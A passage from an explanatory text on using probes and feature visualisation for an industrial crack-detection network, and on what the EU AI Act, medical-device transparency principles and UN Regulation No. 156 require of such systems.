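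The engineer could borrow the idea by training a probe on the 2,048 channels of the last stage to recognise warm light, using a few thousand photographs labelled by lighting. The probe would add about 2,000 multiplications per photograph to the billions that the network already performs, and it could alert staff when a lamp had changed. She could not use it to determine whether the crack score depended on the lighting, because a network can encode something that it doesn't use. It could also recognise only conditions that she had thought to label, whereas she might still find others through synthesis. The published cases all concern language models, so this use of probes is an engineering inference.

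### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of "high-risk" systems. Article 13 requires them to make a system transparent enough for the organisations that use it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must include the system's accuracy, its known limitations and, where applicable, information that helps users to interpret its output. Article 14 requires human oversight by people who can understand the system's limits, resist trusting it automatically, override it and stop it. They must also be able to interpret its output correctly, taking into account, for example, the "interpretation tools and methods available". Neither article mentions feature visualisation by name, and this phrase is the closest either comes to it.

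These duties do not yet apply. The National Law Review's summary of July 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers. A system that only sorts metal parts is not obviously in either group, so the engineer should get legal advice on its classification.

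If the Act did apply, a catalogue of unit images would do little to meet Article 14. A saliency map of the rejected part would be more helpful to staff deciding whether to overrule a rejection. The error rates from the engineer's tests would be more useful than the images for the instructions under Article 13.

In 2024, the American, Canadian and British medical device regulators published joint principles, *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*. The regulators ask manufacturers to communicate a device's intended use, development, performance and, when available, logic, in a form that suits the people who need it. They leave the choice of technique to the manufacturer and don't mention feature visualisation. The US Food and Drug Administration also has guidance on predetermined change control plans, in which a manufacturer describes future changes to a device's software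 and how it will validate each one. A hospital supplier that relied on visualisations could put its repeat tests in such a plan.

In road transport, the relevant rules concern records more than explanations. United Nations Regulation No. 156, on software updates for vehicles, requires manufacturers to identify every version of the software in an approved system, keep data for checking its integrity, and assess whether an update affects the approval. It sets no requirements for explaining neural networks and doesn't mention feature visualisation. A carmaker that added images to a safety file would still need to tie them to an exact software version, as the engineer does with her hashes.

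None of these texts mentions feature visualisation, so a supplier cannot use visualisations as proof of compliance. The supplier may still include them in a file if it also contains the performance data the rules require. A buyer who finds such images there can ask for the detection rate, the false-alarm rate and the version of the network that the images came from.
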